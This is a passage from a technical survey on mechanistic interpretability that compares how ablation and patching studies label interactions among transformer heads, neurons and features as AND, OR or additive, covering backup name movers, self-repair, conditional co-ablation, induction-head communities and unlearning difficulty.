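The measurements clearly match the gate labels only in the first row. They don't support the AND label for duplicate-token and previous-token heads, whose synergy is close to zero. The S-inhibition heads look synergistic in the smaller set and balanced in the larger one, whereas the gate labels imply that they are interchangeable. An appendix to the ten-head study describes these heads as redundancy-dominated, but in its own figures their synergy is five times their redundancy.

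The methods also measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. A gate label describes edges into one receiver, and the same two types of head can have different labels at different receivers. The pair scores describe whole heads and cover every route to the output. Each score is also the maximum over 256 settings of the other eight heads in the smaller set, so a pair that behaves additively in most settings can still have high synergy, high redundancy or both.

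The results also depend on which heads are chosen. The redundancy between duplicate-token and induction heads comes from a single pair in the smaller set. Across the twelve such pairs in the larger set, synergy is nearly as high as redundancy. The ten-head synergy figures are also inconsistent. The appendix puts the strongest pair, an induction head and an S-inhibition head, at 0.193 after subtracting redundancy, but the four pairs of that type average 0.380.

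The scores for single heads need similar care. Restoring either of two name movers while the other nine heads stayed ablated made the result slightly worse (π = −0.05 and −0.24), although both had substantial synergy. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching barely detects these heads. This holds for patching that restores one head at a time, as in denoising, because without the S-inhibition heads a name mover lacks the signal for which name to avoid. The conclusion does not necessarily extend to ablating one head in the intact model.

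A high R doesn't always indicate redundancy either. The third name mover, head 6 in layer 9, has R = 1.37, though its largest gain in any setting is 0.19. Most of that R comes from a setting in which restoring the head *lowers* the logit difference by 1.21. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this as backup behaviour, but a component that becomes harmful is different from one that another component can replace. The two negative name movers have even higher R values, 3.07 and 2.70. An engineer looking for backups should check whether the smallest gain is near zero or well below it.

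### Geneformer and the meaning of a ratio below one

The opposite convention appears in research on Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. He removed features singly and together, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the single effects:

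ratio = |d(A, B, C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

Here d is a standardised change in the activation of another feature in layer 17. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and averaged 0.59 for triplets of features linked to the same biological process. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and contains no gates that need several of these features at once.

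The study traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5, but removed them one at a time. Its evidence about joint effects comes from eight triplets, each tested on 200 cells. Kendiukhov attributes the 0.74 ratio for pairs to an earlier study of 20 pairs, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), but that paper reports removing only single features. The figure doesn't depend on that paper, however, because the pairs within the eight triplets gave ratios of 0.72 to 0.78.

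The conclusion about gates doesn't follow from the ratios. These are effects of removal, for which unit gates predict:

| Relation | Ratio for two components | Ratio for three components |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 |
| OR | Undefined (1/0) | Undefined (1/0) |

If the components of an OR relation have small effects of their own, the ratio is defined but far above 1. The observed ratios lie between the values expected for an AND relation and for additive effects. At a ratio of 0.59, removing one feature has on average about 56% of the effect of removing all three, while in an OR relation it would have almost no effect. Taken at face value, the data are evidence against the kind of redundancy that protects a capability from a single edit, and they are compatible with gates that need several features at once.

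The choice of features makes an AND relation plausible. Each triplet combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier ones could feed the later ones. Kendiukhov's circuit-tracing paper describes such chains. In one, removing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced a related feature in layer 5, which in turn supported a cell-division feature in layer 17. Once the first feature in a chain is removed, removing later ones does little further damage. This would also explain why removing the third feature after the other two added almost nothing for most triplets, which Kendiukhov presents as evidence of redundancy. In the circuit-tracing paper, Kendiukhov interprets the mostly negative effects of single removals as a sign that features carry necessary rather than redundant information.

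The standardised measure raises a further problem. Cohen's d divides an average change by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the changes across cells, as the circuit-tracing paper's description suggests, d isn't additive even when the changes are. Suppose n features have independent effects with the same mean and spread. Removing all of them multiplies the mean change by n but the spread only by √n, so the ratio is

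√n / n = 1/√n

This gives 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets, close to the observed 0.74 and 0.59. If the effects rise and fall together across cells, the ratio can drop as far as 1/n, the value for an AND gate. The published ratios may therefore reflect additive effects, AND relations or a mixture. Reporting the average changes before dividing by their spread would help distinguish these possibilities. Restoring features from a fully ablated state would test for gates in the other direction.

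Interactions between components, whether positive or negative, can distort conclusions based on single components. The LessWrong post *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* reports that in a stress test of Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, non-additive effects were large enough to undermine the usual rankings of components by activation patching.

### The number of subsets

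Calculating every interaction among a set of components requires measuring every subset, and each additional component doubles the number of subsets. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, and 26 heads have about 67 million. Aghilar and colleagues needed about 21 minutes on one processor to test every subset of the ten-head set on all five samples of prompts. At the same rate, testing every subset of 26 heads on just one sample would take about six months.

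Sampling subsets requires less computation but can miss the setting that determines a score. The smallest gain in a sample can be higher than the true minimum, which makes a component look more indispensable than it is. Synergy and redundancy scores for pairs can be too low, because the largest interaction may occur in an untested setting.

For larger models, Aghilar and colleagues also reduce random error by using the same replacement values for all four subsets in a pairwise comparison. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the variance by a median factor of about 890 compared with independent samples. Using the same values slightly increased the variance for three-way XOR, and it doesn't reduce the number of subsets.

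Testing only pairs takes much less computation than testing larger groups as well, and using both removal and restoration covers more relations than either alone. Removal reveals a pure AND relation of any size through its pairs, and restoration does the same for a pure OR relation. Together they also identify every pairwise relation in (A₁ AND A₂) OR A₃. They can miss relations when a capability has two separate three-step routes, either of which is enough. Removing two steps from the same route has no effect because the other route still works, and restoring only those two has no effect because the third is still missing. Pair tests therefore show that the routes can replace each other, but not which steps depend on each other. Disabling one route and then testing the components of the other can identify those steps.

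## Backup components and what it takes to remove a capability

An OR relation can be a case of overdetermination, with both components active all the time, or of preemption, with one component as a backup that acts only after the other fails. Removing A₁, A₂ or both gives the same scores either way. The difference appears in the output of the survivor, A₂:

| | Both always active | A₂ is a backup |
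|---|---|---|
| Output of A₂ in the intact model | 1 | 0 |
| Output of A₂ after removing A₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Score after removing A₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Score after removing A₁ and freezing A₂ | 1 | 0 |

Freezing A₂ means holding it at the output it had in the intact model, so that it cannot respond to the loss of A₁. If the capability survives, A₂ was already supplying it, and if not, the repair depended on A₂ changing its output. An engineer who edited every component that pushes the output towards the answer in the intact model would catch both components if both were active, but would miss a backup.

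### From backup heads to self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backups in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any name movers. After removing the three they knew of, they used path patching to see which heads were now writing the answer, and labelled the eight strongest as backups. In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to failures.

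Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, credit the next step to McGrath and colleagues, who in 2023 removed whole layers, found that later layers compensated, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead, and tested them on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing downstream reacted, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount, so any shortfall is self-repair:

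self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

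Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which lowers the scale to S′ and so amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

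Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. Without the change in scale it would fall by 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this figure both as a share of the removed head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. These shares differ when repair is incomplete. If a model recovers 60% of the direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair. Rushing and Nanda calculated the figure by capping each token's share between 0 and 100%, and they advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate. The kind of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the layer normalisation scale fell on 91% of the selected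 tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

Another source of repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds to P by subtracting 0.7x. Removing P also stops N from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

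Anti-erasure can look like an OR relation. Removing P lowers the score by 0.3x, removing N raises it by 0.7x, and removing both lowers it by 0.3x. The interaction is 0.3x − 0.3x + 0.7x = +0.7x, which has the sign of an OR relation. But N never supplies the capability, so an engineer gains nothing by removing it along with P. A positive interaction is evidence of a backup only if removing the second component alone doesn't improve the score.

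Rushing and Nanda also doubt that the backup name movers serve only as backups, because these heads move names in general text too. When the researchers fed the backups the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, the backups began moving names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the regular name movers, which come earlier, usually cancel it after moving the name. If so, backups can form without dropout or any other training pressure to withstand damage.

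### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues ask how much more a component matters after a known set S of components has gone. Write z₀ for the logits of the intact model and z with a subscript for the logits after removing whatever the subscript names. The effect of removing a component u is measured twice:

δ(u) = z₀ − z_u

δ(u | S) = z_S − z_(S and u)

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To reduce the list to one number, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the changes, weighting each token by the probability p that the intact model gives it, and average over prompts:

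E(v) = average of Σ p_t · (v_t − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_t · v_t

Subtracting v̄ ignores any change that raises all logits equally, since that leaves the probabilities as they were. The conditional co-ablation score is the growth in this number:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

A backup scores high, while a component that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. The method needs two runs per candidate, plus one run of the intact model and one of the model without S. It doesn't require knowing the right answers.

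Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement is necessary in at least some models. Their example has a primary set, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here q is 1 while the primary set is intact and 0 once it is removed, and w is a fixed pattern of changes to the logits. The activations of b and n are both 1 unless ablated, and n doesn't appear in the formula.

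With the primary set intact, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore has no effect, and the slope of the logits with respect to b, (1 − q) · w, is zero. The same is true of n. Because b and n have the same activation, slope and ablation effect, any score computed only from these three quantities ranks them equally. Once the primary set is removed, the bracket equals b, so ablating b takes it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

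A second result connects the score to interactions. By the Möbius transform, the effect of removing several components is the sum of the interactions among them. Subtracting the effect of removing S alone cancels every term without u. Subtracting δ(u) as well leaves exactly the interactions that combine u with one or more members of S. For S = {s₁, s₂}:

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = I(u, s₁) + I(u, s₂) + I(u, s₁, s₂)

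Measuring this total is much cheaper than measuring its terms, but positive and negative terms can cancel within it.

### Recovering the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S and the other 141 heads as candidates. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen candidate that isn't a backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

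| Ranking | Measured on | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, the best gradient-based score | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | Damaged model | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

The last two rows differ because subtracting the intact effect discards heads that were important all along. Dividing by the intact effect works at least as well, at 0.984, but becomes unstable when that effect is close to zero.

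A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have errors at the top when only eight of 141 candidates are correct. The first eight heads included four of the documented backups, and the first twenty included six. An engineer who removed the top eight would miss half of the known backups, although some heads not documented as backups may also take part in the repair.

The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, and Gong and colleagues report that other measurements on the intact model identify backups very well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gives 0.96, although this requires knowing what a backup name mover looks like. Measurements on the intact model can therefore give good clues to which heads are backups, but they can't show how much a backup will contribute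 once the primary heads are gone.

The labels could also bias the results in the method's favour, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone, selecting five heads that attend to names and copy them but contribute little to the answer. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

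Another concern is that removing any three important heads might disrupt the model enough to expose the same candidates. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output distribution and depth in the network. With these sets as S, the method recovered the backups at about 0.40 on fresh prompts, which is below chance, compared with about 0.94 for the name movers and 0.69 for the S-inhibition heads. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the model is damaged.

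The set S doesn't need to be complete, since a single name mover also gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the result to 0.74. The signal doesn't come from layer normalisation. When Gong and colleagues fixed its scale at the values from the intact model, the backups' effects still grew about 81% as much, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

### How much of an OR relation the name movers have

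The same experiments measure how completely the backups take over. The intact margin, or logit difference, was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Loss when removed together | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Removing all eleven heads costs almost twice the sum of their single losses. Treating the name movers as one unit and the backups as another, the interaction is

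1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72

The interaction's positive sign fits an OR relation, and the effects of removing random sets of eleven heads were roughly additive. But if the two groups formed a Boolean OR that carried the whole capability, removing either group alone would have no effect and removing both would have an effect of 2.57, so the interaction would also be 2.57. The measured interaction is 28% of that.

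About half the margin remains after removing all eleven heads, and the damaged model still prefers the right name on 71% of prompts, so the eleven heads are not a cut set for this capability. A bigger loss is easy to produce, but it may come from general damage. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight heads that AtP* ranked highest, accuracy fell to 18%. None of those eight is a documented backup, and the KL divergence on unrelated text was 0.47, compared with 0.09 when they removed the documented backups.

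The backups are already partly active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57 directly to the margin, alongside 2.52 from the name movers and −0.77 from the other 133 heads. Removing the name movers eliminates their 2.52, but the remaining heads make up for most of it. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11, to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17, to 0.39. Just over half of the compensation therefore comes from heads outside the documented backups. Those other heads include the negative name movers, so part of the compensation may be anti-erasure.

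Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model after removing the name movers takes away a further 0.57 of the margin, which confirms that the repair depends partly on the backups changing their behaviour. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of 25%, the backups' output grew at every step. The backups will therefore also partly compensate for an edit that only weakens the primary heads.

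Removing the name movers reduced the margin by 11% here, compared with about 5% in Wang and colleagues' test, which used different prompts and mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

### Weaker evidence from other models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they removed four kinds of heads in turn, froze each remaining head, and recorded how much repair this prevented. The conditional score correlated with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

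They also tested eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by the score. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads, with an average ratio of 6.7 over the families. Choosing the ten heads with AtP*, which uses only the intact model, gave an average of 6.9.

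The experiment shows that the chosen heads matter for copying, but not that they are backups, because Gong and colleagues don't report the damage from removing the ten heads alone. If that damage plus the damage from removing the four induction heads equaled the damage from removing both groups together, the relation would be additive.

### Induction heads and their community

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a study unrelated to the name-mover one, Wang (2026) removed larger groups of heads and did report most of the separate losses. Wang derived the groups from the model's weights by measuring, for each pair of heads, how well the directions the earlier head writes to match those the later head reads from. Wang then linked the pairs that matched unusually well and used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained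 all five of the strongest induction heads.

To measure copying, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The induction gain is the drop in prediction loss from the first 128 tokens to the repeat. The table shows the percentage of this gain that mean ablation removed. It includes only the induction heads inside each community, to make the comparison exact.

| Model | Heads in the community | Induction heads removed | All others removed | Whole community removed | Interaction |
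|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 |

Wang attributes the gap between the five induction heads and the whole community to redundancy. In three of the five models, however, the interaction has the opposite sign from the one redundancy would produce. Removing either the induction heads or the rest of the community is enough to destroy much of the capability, as in an AND relation. This makes sense because induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which are in the rest of the community. The sign is also partly a ceiling effect, since if removing each part destroys more than half of the gain, the two effects must overlap.

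There is an OR relation in GPT-2 small, but it lies one level down. Wang also removed the main previous-token head, head 11 in layer 4, separately from the remaining 24 heads. The results resemble a nested gate in which copying needs the induction heads AND (head 11 OR the other 24):

| Removed | Loss predicted by the gate | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 100% | 60.8% |
| Head 11 in layer 4 | 0% | 1.9% |
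| The other 24 heads | 0% | 13.5% |
| Head 11 and the other 24 | 100% | 72.9% |
| All 30 heads | 100% | 94.7% |

Removing head 11 and the other 24 heads together destroys almost five times the sum of the losses from removing them separately, plausibly because some of the 24 can also pass on the previous token. Only removing fewer heads together would show which ones can. The 13.5% figure is also uncertain as a measure of these particular heads, because removing one of five random control sets of the same size destroyed 36%.

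GPT-2 medium provides more direct evidence that other heads can replace the induction heads. Removing the five induction heads eliminates 4.7% of the gain when the rest of the community is intact, but 18.0% when the rest has already been removed (93.4 − 75.4). Conditional co-ablation is meant to detect this kind of increase. The increase also runs against an impression Rushing and Nanda mention, that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads. However, removing the rest alone eliminates 75.4% of the gain, so the rest must also contain heads that the five can't replace.

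In GPT-2 large, removing the other heads destroys the entire gain, so there is none left to lose when the induction heads are removed afterward. Removing the induction heads first causes only a small loss, perhaps because other heads replaced them. But Wang chose the induction heads by their attention patterns, so they may never have been important for copying. Wang also tested GPT-Neo, but removing random sets of heads destroyed 64% to 97% of its gain, so we can learn little about the community from those results.

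Copying also depends on many neurons. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly they feed the induction heads of GPT-2 small. Removing the top 100 destroyed 0.6% of the gain, the top 300 destroyed 3.4%, and the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%. Without knowing the loss from removing each group of neurons separately, we can't tell whether the neurons replace one another or each add a little.

Removing the whole community works much better than removing only the induction heads, but it also does more damage to the model's predictions on natural text. In GPT-2 small, it raised the loss by 0.51 nats (a unit of prediction loss), compared with 0.09 for removing the induction heads. Wang also tried deleting two directions from the residual stream at every layer, chosen because many heads use them and they carry mostly positional information. This destroyed 82% to 96% of the gain in six models. Such a deletion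 can disable interchangeable heads together without identifying them, but it was far less selective, raising the loss on natural text by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B.

### Facts that resist unlearning

Unlearning methods train a model further instead of removing chosen components, and some facts are harder to remove this way than others. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to use circuits to predict which facts would be harder to remove. They worked mainly with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about fictional authors.

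They first searched for the examples that an unlearning method erased most and least successfully, and extracted one circuit for each group with the integrated-gradients version of EAP. They then extracted a circuit for every other example and measured its similarity to the easy circuit, s_E, and to the hard one, s_H:

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

An example with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is on the easy side.

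The circuit-based difficulty score predicted how well unlearning worked. Averaged over four methods, effectiveness was 57.8 on the benchmark's standard set of facts, 61.1 on a set with low scores and 43.7 on a set with high scores. Unlearning the high-scoring set also removed slightly more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Neither the length of the text nor any obvious topic explained the difference. Still, the score had a correlation of only −0.27 with a rival measure, which is based on how much small changes to the weights affect an example's probability, so researchers don't yet agree on which facts are hard.

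Easy examples shared a few heavily used edges, mostly between early and middle MLP blocks. Hard examples used a wider range of edges, more of them close to the output. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, in which each hard fact is spread across many components that unlearning must change together.

Their data show that the circuits for hard facts, taken together, are spread over many edges, but not that those edges have an OR relation. The counts record how often each edge appears across the circuits of many examples. They would be just as flat if every hard fact depended on its own short chain of edges, and cutting one edge in a chain would then remove its fact. EAP with integrated gradients can't distinguish these cases, because it gives the inputs of AND and OR gates the same scores. Even a large circuit for a single fact could consist of steps that are all necessary. To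 find out whether a hard fact has backups, researchers would need to remove parts of its circuit separately and together, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers.

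## When components do not behave like Boolean gates

Researchers can measure a model's loss after removing components separately and together, then describe the relation between the components as AND, OR or additive. This description relies on five assumptions that can each fail: the three relations cover every case, effects are on or off, the method of removal makes no difference, one relation holds for every input, and the researcher has picked the right components.

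### Majority gates

A majority gate works when at least two of its three inputs are intact. The toy transformer implements one if three heads each write 1 and the activation function is ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2), which is 0 for x ≤ 1 and 1 for x ≥ 2.

| Heads intact | x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head from the intact network changes nothing, and neither does restoring one head to the empty network, so patching one component at a time misses all three heads in both directions. EAP misses them too, because the function is flat at x = 3 and x = 0.

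Greedy search finds two of the three heads. When noising, it removes A₁ without effect, then keeps A₂ and A₃ because also removing either one changes the output to 0. When denoising, it restores A₁ without effect, then keeps A₂ and A₃ because also restoring either one changes the output to 1. Both circuits are {A₂, A₃}, so the labelling rule marks these two heads as additive and leaves A₁ unlabelled. But the three heads are interchangeable, and removing A₂ alone does not change the output. If the two searches test the heads in different orders, they might return {A₁, A₂} for noising and {A₂, A₃} for denoising. The rule would then label identical heads differently, with A₁ as AND, A₂ as additive and A₃ as OR.

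Chen and colleagues can describe a majority gate as a combination of their gates, (A₁ AND A₂) OR (A₁ AND A₃) OR (A₂ AND A₃), but each head appears twice in this expression, and the rule gives each edge only one label. The denoising circuit is still useful to an engineer because {A₂, A₃} is a minimal cut set, so removing both heads destroys the capability.

If a capability needs any two of the components A₁, A₂ and A₃, then A₁ and A₂ have an OR relation when A₃ is intact and an AND relation when A₃ is removed. Removing each pair from the intact network, and restoring each pair after all three are removed, identifies this gate. Testing pairs is not enough for larger gates of this kind. If a capability needs any three of five components, removing two from the intact network has no effect, and neither does restoring two after all five are removed.

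### Components that suppress the behaviour

Some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer, which can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and a third subtracts 2, for a total of 2. A circuit with only one of the positive heads also has a logit difference of 2. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover all of a model's performance with half the positive components and none of the negative ones, and they call this an unsolved problem.

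A suppressor can also block another component. Suppose a capability works if B is intact, or if A is intact and N, which blocks A, is gone:

b ∨ (a ∧ ¬n)

Suppose components A and B can each produce a capability, but a third component, N, blocks A. Removing B from the intact network destroys the capability, and removing N as well restores it. Noising one component at a time finds only B, while denoising finds both A and B, because N is absent from the empty network. The rule therefore labels B additive, because both methods find it, and labels A as OR, because only denoising does. It misses N. The OR label suggests that A can take over from B, but A can do so only once N is removed.

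Completeness tests have the same difficulty. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete under Wang and colleagues' formal criteria. A circuit can also meet the criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that meets them.

Recording the sign of each effect reveals suppressors such as the negative name movers, whose removal raises the score, but not N, because removing N changes nothing while B is intact. To find N, researchers would have to remove B first and then look for components whose removal restores the capability.

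### Thresholds and confidence

In the additive toy network, a pass-or-fail threshold turned additive contributions into an AND or OR relation. A language model's answer has a natural threshold, the point at which another token overtakes the right one, and some prompts are much closer to it than others. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the margin between the two tokens:

| Margin in the intact model | Removals that flip the answer | Apparent relation |
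|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any one neuron | AND |
| 1.5 | Any two | Three of four needed |
| 2.5 | Any three | Two of four needed |
| 3.5 | All four | OR |

The neurons do the same thing in every row. Only the model's initial confidence differs.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports measurements from real models. It responds to a demonstration in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz did not test those neurons, but studied how much of such a group is necessary. The groups tested had 12 MLP neurons each, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

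The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of the chosen neurons into its run on the full question, at the last token. The answer counts as flipped when the logit for "Simba" exceeds the logit for "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
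|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Fit of an additive model (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The effects on the margin were close to additive, although patching a subset typically had about 80% of the summed effects of patching its neurons one at a time. Gate-like patterns appear only when the researcher measures whether the answer flipped. If two separate subsets each flip it, then keeping "Scar" requires leaving part of both subsets unpatched, which is an AND relation. Patching either subset in full produces "Simba", which is an OR relation. Finding separate subsets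 that each flip the answer is therefore not evidence that the right answer has a backup.

Roughly as the arithmetic predicts, separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was initially less confident. Among the 28 flipped answers, 13 of the 15 with an initial margin below 4 had separate flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the questions differ in more than their margins. The selection of neurons also favoured those with strong individual effects, so it may have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

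The cut-off in a search can change a label in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups make up for about 70% of a removed component's effect. If denoising finds the component, it counts as additive if the remaining 30% passes the cut-off for noising, and as OR if it doesn't.

A graded score avoids the arbitrary cut-off. Dividing the interaction of two components by their joint loss gives −1 for AND, 0 for additive and +1 for OR. Mixtures fall in between. For the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues' measurements give 0.72 / 1.30 = +0.55, about halfway between an additive relation and an OR relation. This is more accurate than either label. But the value depends on the choice of score, and an engineer still has to decide how much of a capability must be lost before it counts as removed.

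### Different ways to remove the same neurons

Yavuz also ran a simpler experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, in which the model chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers by their effect under zero ablation. The table gives the median change over ten questions.

| Intervention | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
| Set them to their average on other capital questions | 0% |
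| Use their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use their values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |

Under zero ablation, the neurons appear clearly additive. The sum of their individual effects predicts the effect of every subset almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair interacts. Zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%. Under resampling, however, replacing the neurons has no effect, so they have no relation.

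Zeroing and resampling give different results because these neurons hardly vary. Their typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from its average on other questions by only 0.12. Setting them to zero removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, while resampling replaces that signal with an almost identical one. Miller and colleagues' hand-written transformer showed the same discrepancy. Yavuz shows that it also occurs in a trained language model, and that comparing the neurons with random ones doesn't reveal it.

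The two methods sometimes give similar results. On the two-step questions, Yavuz selected a separate group of neurons by zero ablation. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing this group reduced the margin by 131% of its initial value, and inserting values from another question reduced it by 137%.

Trying several replacement values shows how the model depends on a component. Zeroing tests whether the model depends on the component's output at all, and resampling tests whether it depends on the part of that output that differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. The same components could have a different relation in each test, so a gate label is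 incomplete without the replacement value.

A stricter solution is to require the same result for every value in a range, as Hadad and colleagues do. In their four image networks, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test, depending on the network and the ablation. The test isn't yet feasible for large language models.

### Averages over different prompts

Suppose that half of a task's prompts depend only on head A₁ and the other half only on head A₂. Removing either head costs half the score on average, and removing both costs all of it, so the heads look additive even though no prompt uses both. A mixture of AND and OR relations gives the same averages:

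| First half of the prompts | Second half | Average loss: A₁ | Average loss: A₂ | Average loss: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A₁ matters | Only A₂ matters | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| AND | OR | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Additive | Additive | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Restoring heads to the empty network produces gains equal to these same values, so denoising doesn't distinguish the cases either. The difference matters for editing because removing A₁ halves the score on every prompt in the last row, but in the first two rows it destroys the capability on half the prompts and doesn't affect the other half.

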